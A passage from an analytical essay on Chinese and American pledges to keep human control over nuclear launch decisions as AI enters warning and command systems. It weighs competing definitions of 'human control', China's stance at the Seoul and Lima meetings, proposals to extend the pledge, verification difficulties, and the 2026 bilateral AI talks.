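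Ding and Jiang describe the danger of American software that tracks Chinese launchers, but the Lima sentence does not apply to it. If an American commander uses the software to order a conventional strike, a person has made the decision and nobody has used a nuclear weapon. Such tracking could also weaken human control in Beijing. If Chinese leaders expect to lose their launchers within an hour, they have a reason to adopt launch on warning. That would leave them minutes to decide instead of days, even if both countries kept their promise.

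The phrase "human control" can bear at least three meanings, and they give different results:

| Use of AI | A person must give the order | A person must be able to question and change the plan | People must control every step that informs the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking alarms | Allowed | Allowed if officers can see the evidence and the lower-ranked alarms | Allowed only if people check the ranking |
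| Offering a single launch option | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Tracking launchers for a conventional strike | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The Lima sentence most naturally means that a person must give the order. A stricter definition would improve warning and planning, but none of the three definitions would limit the search for China's missiles. Chinese authors who fear a disarming strike therefore need a separate agreement on what each side may attack.

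### What Beijing has said elsewhere

China's 2021 position paper acknowledges both main fears in the Chinese literature. In a passage that Lonergan quotes, it lists "the deepening of strategic miscalculation", the "escalation of conflicts" and damage to "global strategic balance and stability" among the risks of military AI. It also calls on major countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, a request that applies more to the United States than to China.

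China's November 2025 white paper on arms control combines the no-first-use pledge with plans to improve early warning and command, the functions in which Chinese authors most often propose to use AI. Beijing could use AI in these functions and still consistently claim human control if the term means that a person gives the order to launch. This claim would be harder to defend if people also had to control every step before the order.

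Chinese officials have since applied the phrase more widely. According to Lonergan, the Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Donald Trump in September 2026 affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". This covers civilian as well as military systems, but it is vaguer than the Lima sentence because it does not specify any decision that a person must make. Beijing has not published a list of which steps in a nuclear decision people must perform themselves.

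### Why China stayed out of the Seoul document

China endorsed the general call to action from the first international summit on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, but not the document from the second, held in Seoul in September 2024. The Seoul document asked states to keep human control over actions critical to informing a decision on nuclear weapons, as well as over those that carry it out. Neither China nor the United States joined the declaration at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026.

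Two months after Seoul, Xi accepted the Lima sentence. A reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position and how it had come to agree. Sullivan referred the question to the Chinese and said only that the two countries did not have this agreement when Xi and Biden met at Woodside, California, a year earlier.

Some observers may conclude that China refused in Seoul because it wants AI in its warning system. The wording gives some support to this reading, since the Seoul text covers the information that reaches a leader and the Lima sentence does not. This reading also fits the technical literature, in which Chinese engineers worry more about missing an attack than about false alarms.

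Another reading is that China objected to the forum. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone, and that AI governance has to include developing countries. She was discussing cooperation with Washington, not the Seoul summit, but a government with her view might well refuse a text from a summit led by American allies and then accept a similar idea from an American president who treated it as an equal. Beijing may also have seen no reason to concede in Seoul what it could offer Biden in Lima.

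China endorsed the text from The Hague, so dislike of the forum cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, China could also have accepted the Seoul wording in its talks with Biden, although there is no public record of whether the Americans proposed it. The narrower Lima sentence is therefore modest evidence that China wants to keep its options open on warning. It does little to show that China wants machines to launch missiles, especially since the United States also stayed out of the 2026 declaration.

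### Proposals to widen and deepen the pledge

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS wants to extend the Lima agreement in two directions. *China-US launch AI dialogue* describes a "horizontal" part that would bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and take the pledge to the United Nations. A "vertical" part would add detailed, operational ways to assess and control risks. Sun thinks mutually acceptable red lines are essential because a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic.

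Adding Britain and France would change little, because they and the United States committed in 2022 to human control over both informing and executing nuclear decisions. Adding Russia would matter more, because it inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. An agreement would have to specify whether a person who switches on such a system hours before an attack has made "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

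Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin could have widened the pledge when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI or human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026), nobody announced a timetable or a way to verify an arms-control agreement.

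Taking the pledge to the United Nations would be harder still. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump might make an exception for nuclear weapons, since a rule about them would not slow American companies. But an American official who dislikes AI rules in general could see this one as leading to more of them.

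The vertical part of Sun's plan would do more to address the gaps in the Lima sentence. China and the United States could require that a warning program show the readings from each kind of sensor separately, or that people write every launch plan and include the option of waiting. These examples go beyond the newsletter's account of Sun's proposal, but such rules would define "human control" specifically enough for engineers to build it. Both militaries would also have to decide how much to disclose about their warning systems.

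Other Chinese specialists support parts of this agenda. Cai would limit cooperation to high-risk subjects, including red lines for AI in nuclear command, incident reporting and crisis communication. She insists that each side share as much as it receives. An essay from CICIR warns that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial dangers. It argues that only China and the United States have the resources to lead the world towards effective rules, a position in tension with Cai's view that governance must not become a closed club.

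A ban on AI-enabled attacks against strategic assets would come closer to addressing Chinese fears of disarmament. In his joint publication with Sisson, Jiang Tianjiao proposes banning autonomous attacks on nuclear command. A broader ban could also protect launchers and submarines, and would forbid the United States to use AI in attacking them even when a person gives the order.

Washington would have strong reasons to refuse the broader ban. Some DF-26 brigades threaten American ships with conventional missiles and may also have nuclear ones. If the ban protected every DF-26, American forces could not use AI against missiles that were sinking their ships. If it protected only the nuclear launchers, China would have to identify them, revealing to the United States where part of its deterrent is. An equal ban would also stop China from using AI to attack American missile submarines.

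### How anyone could check

American experts, including Colin Kahl in his exchange with Sisson, object that neither country could verify most of these promises. The governments' agreements so far do not address this problem. Lonergan finds no enforcement or verification in the September 2026 measures and prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps meant to reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other.

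American inspectors at a Chinese launch centre could watch two officers receive an order, check its code and turn their keys. They would not learn whether a program in Beijing had ranked the alarms or written the only option the leader saw. Chinese inspectors at an American centre would have the same difficulty.

Engineers can solve a small part of the problem with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a program's code. Changing a single character of the code produces a different hash. China could give the United States the hash of its warning software, and inspectors could later confirm that the code they were shown still matched it, without reading the code. But they could not be sure that the computers in the bunker were running that code, and they could not learn from the hash what the program does.

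A ban on AI-enabled attacks would be even harder to check. A destroyed launcher looks the same whether a program or an analyst found it. A ban on attacking nuclear command by any means would be simpler, because the victim would at least know that an attack had taken place. Knowing this would help little if the victim found out during a war, but the rule would leave less to argue about over the role of software.

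Storing warheads away from missiles is a physical check on machines. If people need six hours to take warheads out of a depot, drive them to a missile brigade and mount them, no program can start a nuclear war with them before that work is finished. Inspectors would also find it easier to confirm that a missile has no warhead than to interpret a neural network. China has traditionally stored most of its warheads this way, so its peacetime practice has protected human control better than the Lima sentence does. This protection will weaken if China mounts more warheads on its silo missiles so that it can launch on warning.

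Neither government is likely to accept such a rule soon. The United States keeps hundreds of missiles ready to launch and would have to change its practice much more than China would. Beijing would worry that inspectors checking its missiles would learn where they were. The rule would also be dangerous in a crisis, because either side might see the other's first movement of warheads as preparation for an attack.

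### The government talks of 2026

During Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume official talks on AI. The Chinese announcement gave no details of their scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*. Beijing did not confirm that schedule. About four months later, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on AI during trade talks.

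Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced a formal arrangement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
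| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons.

Bessent described the agenda on 10 November in a speech reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". They would also set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. The list did not include nuclear warning or command. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who met in New York before the September summit, also lead their countries' trade talks. That may help the AI dialogue survive other quarrels,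 but it makes officers who understand nuclear warning less likely to take part.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Suppose Chinese warning software mistakes sunlight for an American attack, and missile crews begin to prepare before officers find the error. If Beijing reported the incident, Washington would know why the crews were moving. But China would have to admit that its warning system was unreliable, and its officers could argue that the channel was meant for commercial AI models.

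On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced a broader understanding on military AI that covers conventional operations as well as nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But "involved" is weaker than "control", since a junior officer who presses a button is involved. An American commander who sent aircraft to destroy launchers that AI had found would also comply with the understanding.

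The evidence for the understanding is Bessent's account, and no Chinese text has been published. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Chinese officials may regard it as a restatement of what Xi said in September rather than a new agreement.

As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that the AI dialogue had held its November session. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation there as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The dialogue on nuclear risks that they promised with Putin is separate, and neither government has published anything assigning the use of AI in nuclear warning to either dialogue.
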